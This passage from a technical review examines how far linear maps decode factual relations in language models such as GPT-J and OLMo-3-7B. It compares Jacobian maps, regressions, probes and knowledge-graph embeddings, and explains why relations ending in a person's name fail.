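Take x = 1 and x = −1 as the two example subjects. The outputs are 0.9999 and −0.9999, but the slope at both points is only 0.0009. The average slope W is therefore 0.0009. The two bias terms, 0.9990 and −0.9990, cancel, so b = 0. The Jacobian map is

LRE(x) = β · 0.0009x

This is almost constant, although the line y = 0.9999x passes through both points exactly. Suppose the decoder head produces "trumpet" when the output is above 0.1 and "guitar" otherwise.

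| x | Model | Straight line | Jacobian map, β = 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9999: trumpet | 0.9999: trumpet | 0.0020: guitar |
| 0.5 | 0.9866: trumpet | 0.5000: trumpet | 0.0010: guitar |
| −0.5 | −0.9866: guitar | −0.5000: guitar | −0.0010: guitar |
| −1 | −0.9999: guitar | −0.9999: guitar | −0.0020: guitar |

The straight line gives the model's answer for all four subjects, even where its numbers are inaccurate. The Jacobian map gives "guitar" every time. It would need a β above 220 to get all four right, but Hernandez and colleagues and Rohweder and colleagues tuned β only up to 5. The assumption that justifies averaging Jacobians is that the slope of the nonlinear error averages to zero over the subjects. The example violates this assumption, because the slope of the error relative to the straight line is −0.999 at both points.

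Hernandez and colleagues found a milder version of this effect in GPT-J, where the averaged W underestimated how much the output changes from one subject to another. They calculated the true change by integrating the Jacobian, which adds up the small changes along the path between the two subjects. The true change was 2.5 times the predicted one for an athlete's sport, 3.1 times for the category of an object, 4.2 times for capital cities and 4.3 times for the birthplace associated with a name. They attribute the discrepancy partly to layer normalization, which rescales hidden states and so removes information about their size. The multiplier β is meant to compensate, but its value of 2.25 is too small for all four relations. They did not report the factor for chief executives or parents, so a much larger factor might explain part of those failures.

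A regression avoids this problem because it uses the subjects' actual outputs and ignores the local slopes, but it needs many more examples. Even the training pairs in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* are fewer than the dimensions of a hidden state, so infinitely many affine maps fit them perfectly. Ridge regression selects one map by minimizing

Σᵢ ‖oᵢ − (Wsᵢ + b)‖² + λ‖W‖²

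The second term penalizes large matrix entries, and the paper sets λ = 1. Ridge regression reduced the error on new subjects by 62% to 84% compared with ordinary least squares, which here means the perfect fit with the smallest entries. The ranking of relations by faithfulness hardly changed, with Spearman correlations of at least 0.98 between the two methods. So how a regression handles scarce data makes little difference to which relations score low.

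### Measuring the direction instead of the answer

The cosine gain from the same paper measures linearity without decoding any token. It is the average, over new subjects, of

cos(Ws + b, a) − cos(s, a)

The vector a is the average hidden state of the object's tokens, in a text where the correct answer follows the question. Because a covers every token of the object, two people who share a first name count as different answers. The map's output also receives credit if it is close to a without matching it exactly.

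Across 28 relations, the cosine gain correlates strongly with faithfulness (Pearson r = 0.86 to 0.90, depending on the model). The two measures use separate ridge regressions, since faithfulness requires a map to the output state. Some faithfulness scores are imprecise, because a relation could be included with only three test subjects that the model answered correctly. Even so, the correlation is strong evidence that exact matching of first tokens does not by itself determine which relations look linear.

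The chief executive relation fits the pattern less well than this correlation suggests. Its gain of 0.62 and the father relation's gain of 0.69 are both close to average, since the mean gain over all 28 relations ranges from 0.53 to 0.71 across the four models. Yet both relations have near-zero faithfulness in GPT-J and OLMo-3-7B.

A map can do well on this measure without telling names apart. Suppose every name's hidden state consists of a shared part of length 3 and an individual part of length 1 at right angles to it. A map that always returns the shared part has a cosine similarity of 3/√10, or about 0.95, with every name. The cosine gain can therefore hide failures that faithfulness reveals, particularly when all objects are of the same kind.

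One map per relation may also be too few, because a relation may contain several groups of facts that each need a different map. This could explain why the paper finds especially wide gaps between the quarter of subjects with the largest gains and the quarter with the smallest for headquarters, product makers, mothers and fathers. However, fitting separate maps for car makers and for software and technology companies raised the average gain by only 0.018 and 0.009, respectively.

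### Matching the probabilities of a few answers

Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, test for a linear relationship in a different way. Their subjects are whole sentences, and their relations are questions about a sentence, such as what tense it is in. For each question they choose a small set of allowed answers, here "past", "present" and "future". They record the probabilities that the model gives to these answers when it sees both the sentence and the question. They then train a linear probe to predict the same probabilities from the hidden state of the sentence alone:

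q(y | s) = exp(w_y · s + b_y) / Σ_y′ exp(w_y′ · s + b_y′)

Each allowed answer y has its own weight vector w_y and constant b_y. Training minimizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's probabilities p and the probe's probabilities q, averaged over sentences:

KL(p, q) = Σ_y p(y) · log [p(y) / q(y)]

The divergence is zero only when the model and the probe give identical probabilities. If the model gives "past" a probability of 0.98 and the other two answers 0.01 each, while the probe gives 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the divergence is about 0.05. Under faithfulness, this would be a perfect match.

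This notion of linearity is stricter than faithfulness in one way, because the probabilities must match, not only the top answer. It is easier to satisfy in other ways. The probe only has to choose among the allowed answers, whereas an LRE must rank the right token above every other token in the vocabulary. The probe also learns from thousands of sentences, and its weights do not have to pass through the model's decoder head.

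Valer and colleagues used four datasets, training on 80% of the sentences and testing on the rest. The table gives the results for the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The F1 score measures agreement with the model's top answer, and 1 is perfect. The control is the same probe trained on hidden states from the wrong sentences.

| Question | Sentences | Allowed answers | F1, probe | F1, control | KL, probe | KL, control |
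|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which language? | 9,542 | 20 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 2.04 |
| Which tense? | 10,000 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.57 |
| Fact or opinion? | 8,090 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| True or false? | 9,123 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.49 |

The smaller Gemma-2-2B was less consistent. Its F1 score for languages was only 0.62. When asked whether each sentence was fact or opinion, it gave nearly the same probabilities every time, and a probe can reproduce those without using the hidden state. Valer and colleagues detect such cases with a collapse score, which is close to 1 when the model's answers hardly vary. Gemma's score for this question was 0.91.

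The Jacobian method, run on the same datasets, came close to the probe for true and false statements but could not approximate the models' answers to the other three questions. This shows that a trained probe can find a linear relationship even when the LRE score is low. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the two methods used different prompts. The best β was 5 in four of the eight combinations of model and question. Since 5 was also the largest value tried, a larger one might have worked better.

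These results do not extend directly to names of people. The probe needs a weight vector for every answer and can learn it only from examples with that answer. The dataset has 287 chief executives for 298 companies, so nearly every company in a test set would have an answer that never occurred in training.

### When two models must share a linear relation

The formulation that Valer and colleagues test comes from Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, a theoretical paper presented at the AISTATS conference in 2025. It asks whether a linear relation is a fact about what a model predicts or only about how it happens to arrange its hidden states. The starting point is the formula for the probability of a next token y after a text x:

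p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

Here f(x) is the final hidden state and g(y) is the decoder head's vector for the token y. Different choices of f and g can give exactly the same probabilities. For example, a second model could multiply every hidden state by an invertible matrix M and every token vector by the inverse transpose of M, which leaves all the dot products unchanged.

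This change cannot destroy a linear relation. Suppose that in the first model an affine map leads from the state of a subject s to the state after the subject and a question q:

f(s, q) = A f(s) + a

The second model's states are f̃ = Mf, so

f̃(s, q) = M A M⁻¹ f̃(s) + M a

This is again an affine map, with a different matrix and constant.

An exception can arise when hidden states contain information that the decoder head ignores. Suppose each hidden state is a pair (u, v) and every token vector has zero as its second number, so only u affects the output. The first model copies v into u when it reads the question, which is a linear relation. A second model could store v³ instead of v and take the cube root when it reads the question. Both models would give identical probabilities for every text, but the relation would be linear only in the first.

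Marconato and colleagues prove that if a linear relation uses only the parts of the hidden states and token vectors that contribute to their dot product, then either all models with the same output probabilities have the relation or none do. This condition always holds when the hidden states and the differences between token vectors each span the whole space.

The theorem is of limited use for comparing GPT-J and OLMo-3-7B. It applies to models that share a vocabulary and assign exactly equal probabilities to every text, and these two do not meet those conditions. It also concerns final hidden states, whereas an LRE starts from an early or middle layer, where two models with identical outputs could still differ. The theorem does make it harder to dismiss a linear relation as an accident of one model's internal coordinates.

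### Failures that remain

Linear maps still almost completely fail to decode chief executives, fathers and mothers after every correction for inflated scores, because shared first tokens, tuning on the scored subjects and lucky guesses could only have raised those scores. The maps also still partly fail on constellations and the two superhero relations, since few of the objects in these relations share a first token. For a person's university and the gender of a name in OLMo-3-7B, the maps seem to partly succeed before the corrections but probably fail after them, because giving the same answer every time might score about as well.

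The evidence against the Jacobian map is strong, but it is less certain that no affine map can decode the three worst relations. Hernandez and colleagues' regression on chief executives used only eight examples, and the cosine gains for chief executives and fathers are close to average. A better test would train a map on many companies or people, pass its output through the model's own decoder head and score the complete name. It would also need to edit the hidden state to check whether the model uses what the map extracts.

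## What happens when a subject has several correct answers?

A linear map can represent a relation in which a subject has several correct objects, because a language model's decoder head can give high scores to many tokens from a single output vector. Some stricter definitions of linearity exclude many of these relations for any set of vectors, so a failure under such a definition is not evidence about a particular model. The standard test of linear relational embeddings avoids the issue by considering only the object that the model ranks first.

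### Four cardinalities

The cardinality of a relation is how many objects a subject can have and how many subjects can share an object. Much of the work on how cardinality limits vector models comes from research on knowledge graphs, databases of facts stored as triples. In *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data* (2013), Bordes, Usunier and colleagues sorted relations into four classes by the average number of objects per subject and of subjects per object, labeling a side "one" if its average was below 1.5 and "many" otherwise. In FB15k, their set of about 592,000 facts from the database Freebase, each class contains between 22% and 29% of the relations.

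| Cardinality | Example | Exact translation | Exact matrix product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | Country → capital | Possible | Possible |
| Many-to-one | Landmark → country | Impossible | Possible |
| One-to-many | Country → cities | Impossible | Impossible |
| Many-to-many | Actor → films | Impossible | Impossible |

The last two columns show whether a single operation can turn each subject's vector into exactly the vectors of its objects, assuming different entities have different vectors.

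### Translations, matrices and hyperplanes

Bordes and colleagues' model, TransE, represents a relation as a translation. It adds a fixed vector r to the subject's vector s, and the result should be close to the object's vector o. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Knowledge Graph Embedding by Translating on Hyperplanes* (2014), worked out what happens if the result has to equal o exactly. The Eiffel Tower (s₁) and the Louvre (s₂) are both in France, so

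s₁ + r = o and s₂ + r = o, which gives s₁ = s₂

If a relation is modeled as adding a vector r to the subject's vector s, a subject with two correct objects, such as two landmarks, creates a conflict. The sum s + r would have to equal both object vectors, o₁ and o₂, so the two objects would need the same vector.

Neither a matrix nor a nonlinear function can map one subject to two different objects, because a function has only one output for each input. A matrix can, however, map different subjects to the same object, because Ws₁ = Ws₂ whenever W maps s₁ − s₂ to zero. For example, a matrix that keeps the first number and replaces the second with zero maps both (3, 1) and (3, 5) to (3, 0).

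These limits apply when s + r must equal o exactly, which TransE does not require in practice. It is trained only to make the distance between s + r and o smaller for true triples than for false ones. Bordes and colleagues tested it by removing the subject or object from a true triple and ranking every entity in the graph as a replacement. They excluded all other correct answers from the ranking, so a model was not penalized for preferring one of them. The table shows how often the missing entity ranked in the top ten on FB15k. It includes an older model, Structured Embeddings (SE), which multiplies the subject by one matrix and the object by another and compares the two products.

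| Cardinality | TransE, object missing | SE, object missing | TransE, subject missing | SE, subject missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 43.7% | 34.9% | 43.7% | 35.6% |
| One-to-many | 19.7% | 14.6% | 65.7% | 62.6% |
| Many-to-one | 66.7% | 68.3% | 18.2% | 17.2% |
| Many-to-many | 50.0% | 41.3% | 47.2% | 37.5% |

TransE finds the correct object more often for many-to-one relations than for one-to-one relations, even though a translation cannot move several different vectors to exactly the same point. The vectors for the landmarks of France only have to be close enough together that France is among the nearest entities after the translation. Both TransE and SE do worst when they have to find one particular entity among many correct ones, and SE's matrices do not help with this. Bordes and colleagues show that SE can represent everything TransE can if its vectors have one more dimension.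 They attribute SE's lower scores to difficult training, since it also did worse than TransE on a sample of the training facts (35.5% against 42.7%).

Several correct objects can also lie close to the same translated vector. When TransE predicts which counties adjoin Camden County, New Jersey, its top three answers are Burlington, Atlantic and Gloucester, all of which are correct.

Wang and colleagues' own model, TransH, allows one-to-many relations even under exact equality. It gives each relation a hyperplane, which is a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the whole space, and a vector w of length 1 at right angles to it. The model removes the part of each entity's vector that points along w and compares what remains:

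s − (w·s)w + d = o − (w·o)w

Here d is the relation's translation vector. Two cities whose vectors differ only along w are identical after this step, so both can satisfy the equation for the same country. TransH checks whether a given subject and object fit the relation, rather than computing the object from the subject. Wang and colleagues report better results than TransE for one-to-many, many-to-one and many-to-many relations. They also report better results for one-to-one relations, where the constraint does not apply, so the constraint cannot account for the whole improvement.

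Later researchers asked which models can represent any set of facts. A model is fully expressive if, for every possible division of triples into true and false, some choice of vectors separates the two groups. According to *Learning Representations of Entities and Relations* (2022), TransE and two of its extensions are not fully expressive, but ComplEx and SimplE, which score a triple by multiplying its vectors together, are. *From Knowledge Graph Embedding to Ontology Embedding* (2018) warns that a model without this property can lead to unwarranted inferences, because representing some facts as true forces it to represent others as true. However, full expressiveness only describes a model's capacity. *Knowledge Graphs* (2020) notes that the model TuckER is trivially fully expressive, since with enough dimensions it can store the entire graph.

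### Several answers from one output vector

A linear relational embedding also scores objects by multiplication. If g(o) is the decoder head's vector for the token o, the score of o for a subject s is

(βWs + b) · g(o)

Many tokens can have a high score at once. Suppose a decoder head has three tokens, with vectors (1, 0) for "English", (0, 1) for "Hindi" and (−1, 0) for "French". Suppose also that a linear map produces the following output states for the languages of two countries.

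| Subject | Output state | English | Hindi | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | (3, 3) | 49.9% | 49.9% | 0.1% |
| United Kingdom | (3, −3) | 99.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

India has two correct answers, one of which is also correct for the United Kingdom, and the map handles both countries. A linear map can therefore decode one-to-many and many-to-many relations, as long as the test is which tokens score highly, not whether the output equals each object's vector.

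### A definition based on an exact equation

Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, use a definition that does require equality. They call a relation linear if there are two matrices L and R such that

Le₁ + Re₂ = 0 if and only if the words with vectors e₁ and e₂ are related

The equation has to fail for unrelated pairs, because otherwise setting both matrices to zero would make every relation linear. Few relations meet the condition perfectly, so Nedumpozhimana and colleagues measure how close each one comes. They find the matrices that minimize the average of ‖Le₁ + Re₂‖² over the related pairs, while keeping ‖Le₁ + Re₂‖² at 1 or more for every unrelated pair. The minimum average is the relation's error, which is zero if the relation meets the condition perfectly.

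The experiment used 100 BATS word pairs per relation, twice the original number. If a word had several correct partners, each combination was added as a separate pair. The unrelated pairs came from combining every first word with every second word and removing the related pairs. The word vectors came from GloVe, which gives each word a fixed vector of 300 numbers, and from the final layers of two transformers, RoBERTa and ModernBERT. No prompt expressed the relation, so the experiment measures how word vectors are arranged, not how a model gets from a subject to an answer.

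| Relations | GloVe | RoBERTa | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflectional (average of 10) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Derivational (average of 10) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encyclopedic (average of 10) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Lexicographic (average of 10) | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Binary antonyms (lexicographic) | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Part and whole (lexicographic) | 1.30 | 1.11 | 1.17 |

Nedumpozhimana and colleagues conclude that one-to-one relations are more likely to be linear, while one-to-many and many-to-many relations are harder to approximate. They also observe that Hindi and Malayalam fit the equation for India better than English does, which they attribute to English's more diffuse association with the country.

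### Overlapping pairs fail in any embedding

At least part of these errors follows from the definition, by an argument that does not appear in their paper. Suppose the dataset lists India–English, UK–English and India–Hindi as related, and UK–Hindi as unrelated. Writing each word for its vector, the definition requires

L·India + R·English = 0

L·UK + R·English = 0

L·India + R·Hindi = 0

The first two equations give L·UK = L·India. Substituting this into the third gives

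L·UK + R·Hindi = 0

UK–Hindi therefore also satisfies the equation, although by definition it must not. This contradiction arises for any vectors, in any number of dimensions. It also arises with nonlinear maps, because any two functions f and g with f(e₁) = g(e₂) for related pairs lead to the same result. TransH has the same problem if its equation must hold exactly.

Overlap also prevents the error from being very small. Let u, v and w be the values of Le₁ + Re₂ for India–English, UK–English and India–Hindi. The value for UK–Hindi is v + w − u, which must have a length of at least 1. The lengths of u, v and w therefore add up to at least 1, so the average of their squares is at least 1/9, or about 0.11.

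The same example shows another possible explanation for the result about English. If the four words have vectors that contain no information about meaning, such as vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, solving Nedumpozhimana and colleagues' optimization problem gives an error of 0.17 for India–English and 0.09 for each of the other two pairs. English fits worse only because it connects India to another country, not because the embedding represents the two languages differently.

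A relation can be one-to-many without any two subjects sharing an answer. If no two countries shared a language, for example, L could give each country its own vector and R could send all of that country's languages to the negative of that vector. The equation would then hold for exactly the correct pairs.

The counts in the paper suggest that one of the derivational relations is of this kind, although Nedumpozhimana and colleagues describe them all as one-to-one. The largest numbers of related and unrelated pairs are 202 and 20,200. If both belong to the same relation, its 20,402 combinations must come from 101 words on one side and 202 on the other. Each of the 202 words then occurs in only one related pair, so there is no overlap and the error is zero.

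### Zero error with more dimensions than pairs

An error of zero is weak evidence that an embedding represents a relation linearly. Joining the GloVe vectors of two words gives 600 numbers, and no derivational relation has more than 202 related pairs. At least 398 independent directions are therefore at right angles to all the related pairs. Matrices that respond only to these directions give exactly zero for every related pair. An unrelated pair usually has some component in these directions, so multiplying the matrices by a large enough number raises its value above 1 while the related pairs stay at zero.

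For a relation without overlap, this works whenever the word vectors on each side are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others). Random 300-dimensional vectors for 202 words would almost certainly meet this condition. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues assigned random vectors to words missing from GloVe's vocabulary, and these would not have raised the error. They did not test the matrices on pairs left out of the fitting, so the zeros do not show whether the matrices capture a general pattern or only fit the list.

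Overlap is the most likely reason for the difference between morphology and encyclopedic knowledge, since countries share languages and different things share colors. The number of pairs does not explain it. The encyclopedic relations have between 104 and 284 related pairs, which also leaves more than 300 free directions in GloVe, yet their average error is 0.47. The lexicographic relations average 965 pairs and have up to 1,988, so both overlap and too few dimensions may affect some of them.

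Overlap alone cannot produce the errors above 1 for parts and wholes. Setting L to zero and choosing an R that sends every second word to the same vector of length 1 gives an error of exactly 1, regardless of overlap. Such an R exists if the vectors of the second words are linearly independent. An error above 1 must therefore come from having too many words for the number of dimensions, or from the search method, which derives a fixed set of directions from the related pairs and optimizes only their weights, so it does not consider all possible matrices.

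Xia and Kalita's GPT-J results are better evidence that the morphological relations in BATS are linear, because they tested their maps on word pairs they had not used to build them. The same maps also matched more than half of GPT-J's answers on the encyclopedic and semantic relations, so a relation type that does poorly under the exact equation can still be partly decodable when the test scores only the top answer.

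### One listed object per subject

The dataset of 47 relations lists only one object for each subject, even when others are correct. Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which they call the single-object assumption. They argue it does not affect their results, because faithfulness compares the map's output with the object the model predicts. They suggest future work could test how well the map reproduces the model's whole distribution of candidate objects.

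Their argument is right about the comparison, but the listed object determines which subjects enter the test. If a person is both a lawyer and a politician and the dataset lists only "lawyer", a model that answers "politician" is marked wrong, and the person is excluded from the test. GPT-J gives the listed occupation for only about 132 of 821 people. Some of its other answers may be true, but the relation's faithfulness score leaves them out. The prompt's wording is less likely to be a problem, since three phrasings gave scores between 0.41 and 0.46.

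Faithfulness can also mislead for the remaining subjects, because a near miss may be another correct answer. Suppose the model's output state for India in the invented example is (3.1, 3.0), so "English" is slightly ahead of "Hindi". The table compares two possible maps. The last column gives the KL divergence between the model's probabilities and the map's.

| | Output state | English | Hindi | Top answer matches | KL divergence |
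|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | (3.1, 3.0) | 52.4% | 47.5% | – | – |
| Map 1 | (3.0, 3.1) | 47.4% | 52.4% | No | 0.005 |
| Map 2 | (3.0, −3.0) | 99.5% | 0.2% | Yes | 2.16 |

Map 1 reproduces the model's probabilities almost perfectly but fails the test. Map 2 passes even though it no longer recovers Hindi at all. A high faithfulness score therefore does not show that a map recovers more than one correct answer.

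Existing measurements do not fill this gap. Valer and colleagues compare whole distributions, but for properties of sentences rather than facts with several correct objects. Rohweder and colleagues count only how many subjects share an object. The average ranges from 1 to 189 across their 28 relations and is highest for landmarks and continents. It correlates weakly with faithfulness (p = 0.064), but this result concerns many-to-one relations and does not show what happens when one subject has many objects.

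### How models list several answers

In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) studied how models produce several answers in a row. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. They analyzed only the lists in which all three answers were correct.

| Task | Subjects | Llama-3-8B, all correct | Mistral-7B, all correct |
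|---|---|---|---|
| Country → cities | 168 | 72.6% | 69.0% |
| Artist → songs | 2,077 | 12.6% | 9.9% |
| Actor → films | 8,790 | 14.6% | 11.0% |

Yan and Jia attribute the low scores for songs and films partly to obscure subjects, outdated data and strict matching of titles. Even so, at least 200 correct lists remained for each model in both tasks.

Yan and Jia found that the models raise the scores of all three answers at every step and then lower the scores of those already given, rather than using different attention heads to retrieve a different answer each time. They applied the decoder head to the separate outputs of the attention and multilayer perceptron (MLP) parts of each layer, at the last token before each answer. A positive score means that this part of the layer makes the token more likely.

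In the middle layers, attention mainly copies information about the subject to the last token. From there to the late layers, the MLPs raise the scores of all three answers, including any that the model has already written. From about layer 28, attention and the MLPs lower the scores of earlier answers. Around layer 25, attention also raises the answers' scores directly, but this effect is clear only for cities and is much weaker for songs and films.

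Two interventions support this account. Yan and Jia added noise to the subject's tokens and then restored the original values in selected parts of the network. At its peak, the restoration raised the probability of the model's answer by about 0.55 or more. Doing the same to the earlier answers had an effect of similar size. Yan and Jia also blocked attention from the last token to particular earlier tokens and measured how the MLP outputs changed. The changes showed that the MLPs use the subject to raise the scores of all the answers. The MLPs use earlier answers to avoid repetition and, to a smaller extent, to find new answers.

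Yan and Jia plotted scores only for the subject and the three answers that the model went on to give, so their plots do not show whether scores for cities in other countries also rise. They used a single prompt template for each task and model, and they caution that applying the decoder head to early layers can be unreliable. They also could not separate the layers that retrieve an answer from those that amplify an answer already present.

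In the prompt, the country comes before the list, and in these models a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. The state for "China" is therefore the same whether the model is about to write Beijing, Shanghai or Guangzhou. A single linear map from that state would give the same ranking at every step, so it could not remove the cities already listed, though it might still rank all three highly. Yan and Jia did not fit linear maps, but their lists would allow a direct test of whether a model's three answers are also the three highest-ranked tokens of one map.

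## Why do relations that end in a person's name fail most?

Linear maps probably fail to decode relations such as father, mother and chief executive because a map estimated from a few people contains nothing about anyone else's relatives, and because there are hundreds of possible names. A large answer range (the set of distinct objects that a relation has in the dataset) does not by itself prevent a linear map from decoding a relation.

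The failure is surprising because some of the easiest relations to decode have the same form. Linear maps decode past tenses almost perfectly, even though almost every verb has its own past tense, just as almost every subject in these relations has its own object.

### The answer-range conjecture

Hernandez and colleagues noticed that their maps did worst when the answers were names of people or companies. They suggest that the set of possible names may be too large for the model to encode linearly at a single layer, so that it relies on a more complicated procedure, possibly across several layers. They did not test this explanation.

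Relations with more distinct objects tend to have lower faithfulness scores. Across the 28 relations scored for both models, the Spearman correlation between the two is about −0.71 in GPT-J and −0.70 in OLMo-3-7B.

But the number of objects doesn't explain some large differences between relations. In GPT-J, the relation from products to their makers (all companies) scores less than half as high as the one from people to their native languages, though both have 30 distinct objects.

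The count also depends on how many examples the researchers collected. Their list has 76 past tenses, but English has thousands of verbs, and the length of the list doesn't affect a map built from eight verbs.

### How many facts one map can hold

A hidden state in GPT-J has d = 4,096 numbers, so an affine map between two such states has d² + d adjustable numbers. Sending one subject to a particular output state imposes d equations, so the map can do this for up to d + 1, or 4,097, subjects.

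To see this more exactly, append a 1 to each subject's hidden state. Let the extended states of n subjects be the columns of a matrix S, and let their output states be the columns of a matrix O. The map has to satisfy

[W b] S = O

If the columns of S are linearly independent, this equation has a solution for every O. The columns are independent for up to d + 1 subjects in general position (with no accidental alignment between their states).

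GPT-J gets far fewer facts right than this, with about 206 fathers, 183 mothers and 90 chief executives. Unless the subjects' hidden states are unusually aligned, each relation has an affine map that reproduces all of these answers exactly.

The limit is much higher when only the top-scoring token has to be right, as in the faithfulness test. According to *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024), a matrix can then store about d² associations instead of d, up to logarithmic factors, provided that every subject has a different object. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, derived the exact threshold for random vectors when d is large. A matrix can store p associations as long as

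p log p < d²/2

The logarithm arises because each correct object has to score higher than p − 1 others, and the highest of many random scores rises with their number. For d = 4,096, the formula gives about 630,000 associations. Giorlandino and colleagues also show that limiting the rank of the matrix to a quarter of the maximum lowers the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.31, which still allows about 400,000. A model's hidden states for real people are not random vectors, so these numbers are a rough guide, but they are thousands of times larger than the number of fathers in the test.

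The number of possible answers therefore does not rule out a linear map for the tested facts. However, a map fitted in this way could be a lookup table that stores the names itself. Such a map would work just as well if each person's hidden state were a random vector with no information about parents. The usual test is harder to pass because it builds the map from eight subjects and applies it to others, whose answers have to come from their own hidden states.

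The capacity argument also leaves part of the conjecture open, because it covers only what a matrix can store. It doesn't show whether GPT-J can write a parent's name into a person's hidden state alongside everything else it stores there.

### Systematic and arbitrary relations

An invented example with two-dimensional vectors shows the difference between fitting known subjects and predicting new ones. Four subjects, A, B, C and D, have hidden states at the corners of a square, and we fit an affine map to A, B and C. Since D's state is B + C − A, every affine map must give D the output of B plus the output of C minus the output of A.

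| Subject | Hidden state | Output, systematic relation | Output, arbitrary relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 3) |
| B | (1, 0) | (1, 2) | (0, 2) |
| C | (0, 1) | (0, 3) | (1, 2) |
| D | (1, 1) | (1, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Map's prediction for D | | (1, 3) | (0, 1) |

The systematic relation adds 2 to the second number. The arbitrary relation has the same four outputs in a different order. The map fits A, B and C perfectly in both cases, but it predicts D's object correctly only for the systematic relation. For the arbitrary relation, its prediction is closest to B's object.

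Relations between word forms behave like the systematic relation. Xia and Kalita's maps matched nearly all of GPT-J's answers for words not among the examples. The matrix alone often reproduced the full derived form, and it tended to rank the correct form above the bare stem. So the maps must capture something that new words share with the examples.

No comparable rule maps a person to their mother's name. Knowing the mothers of eight people gives almost no information about the mother of a ninth, except perhaps her surname or the language of her name.

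Even when a linear map is fitted to more examples, it still does worse on new subjects than on the ones it was fitted to. When *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* used maps that exactly fit three quarters of each relation's pairs, the average cosine gain was 0.15 to 0.24 lower on the remaining pairs than on the fitted ones, depending on the model. These averages cover all 28 relations, not just those that end in a person's name.

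An arbitrary relation can still look systematic inside a model. Nothing about the word "France" indicates that its capital is Paris, but linear maps decode most capitals. One way this could work is that enrichment adds the object to every subject's hidden state in the same format:

s = x + M g(o)

Here g(o) is the decoder head's vector for the object, M is a matrix that is the same for all subjects, and x is everything else in the hidden state. A linear map that undoes M and removes x could recover any object, including objects absent from the examples.

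The low scores for parents suggest that GPT-J and OLMo-3-7B do not store parents' names in a uniform format at the layers where the tests read the hidden state. The scores do not show whether the names are missing from these states or present in a form that varies from person to person.

### Compressing 47 maps into one network

Christ and colleagues looked for what the maps of different relations have in common. They replaced the separate matrices with a tensor network, which builds all of them from a small set of shared parts. In their simpler design, the matrix for a relation R is

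W_R = P_o (Σ_k r_k T_k) P_s

The matrix P_s compresses the subject's hidden state to between 10 and 300 numbers, and P_o expands the result back to full size. Relations share the same small matrices T_k and differ only in the weights r_k, which the network calculates from a vector that represents the relation. A constant 1 appended to the subject's state supplies the bias.

For GPT-J, 47 separate matrices contain about 788 million numbers, while the network needs about 932,000 with 100 dimensions on each side and eight weights per relation. Christ and colleagues trained such networks to predict the first token of the correct object. Those with fewer than a million parameters scored higher than the Jacobian maps, which averaged 0.41, and used their parameters more efficiently than low-rank matrices trained separately for each relation.

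The networks had trained on the facts used for scoring, while each Jacobian map came from eight examples, so this comparison mainly measures how compactly a network can store known facts. When tested on new subjects after training on three quarters of the pairs, a network matched or beat the accuracy of always guessing the most frequent answer on only 34 of the 47 relations.

Christ and colleagues repeated the test on an extended collection of 79 relations. The network beat the majority guess for 49 relations, equaled it for eight and did worse for the other 22. Its average score was 0.42, compared with 0.30 for the majority guess, so it achieved only 17% of the possible improvement. But a perfect score may have been impossible, because Christ and colleagues scored the answers against the true objects, even for facts that GPT-J may not know.

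Another experiment used a fixed random vector in place of each subject's and object's vector. Small networks then failed to learn even the training facts. A full-size matrix has room to memorize many random pairs, so the small networks' failure suggests that they depend on regularities in the real hidden states.

### Maps that extract shared properties

To find these regularities, Christ and colleagues applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. For example, if the map from an occupation to its associated gender also works for university degrees, it cannot depend on anything specific to occupations.

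Most maps worked best on their own relation, but several scored above 0.7 on another one. The maps for the genders associated with occupations, degrees and personal characteristics were almost interchangeable, scoring about 0.65 in every combination. The occupation map did better on characteristics than the map built for them. The maps for the inside and outside colors of fruit could also replace each other, although both scored only about 0.3.

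In the extended collection, relations formed blocks around shared properties such as country and antonym. Maps from one block scored zero on subjects from unrelated blocks. One block contained relations whose answer repeats part of the subject, such as a theorem named after a mathematician. Some expected groups did not appear. Gender split into one block for roles and another for names, and the relations about age had nothing in common. The blocks also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-NeoX-20B.

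Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly extract coarse properties, such as a country or a gender, and do not represent specific relations between subjects and objects. Their networks could produce maps for relations absent from training, but in the extended collection this succeeded only when the training set contained another relation whose map was nearly interchangeable with that of the absent one.

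Arithmetic was an exception. Christ and colleagues built 50 relations such as "number plus 6" and trained a network on about three quarters of them. The maps it produced for the remaining relations gave the correct answer 96% of the time on average. "Number plus 6" has 195 pairs, each with a different answer, while company headquarters has only 163 distinct answers. A linear map can handle a one-to-one relation with nearly 200 answers when the answers follow a rule. The test was easier than it would be for names, because the network had seen the same numbers in other relations.

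### Why a unique name is not a shared property

A map that extracts properties is of little use when almost every subject has a different answer. Many landmarks are in France, so a direction that carries this information for one French landmark is likely to carry it for others. For mothers, the corresponding property is having a particular woman as a mother, which applies to one or two people in the dataset. A map could still extract what the answers have in common, such as being a personal name, without identifying the right name. This explanation is an inference from the results of Christ and colleagues, who did not examine why the maps fail for parents and chief executives.

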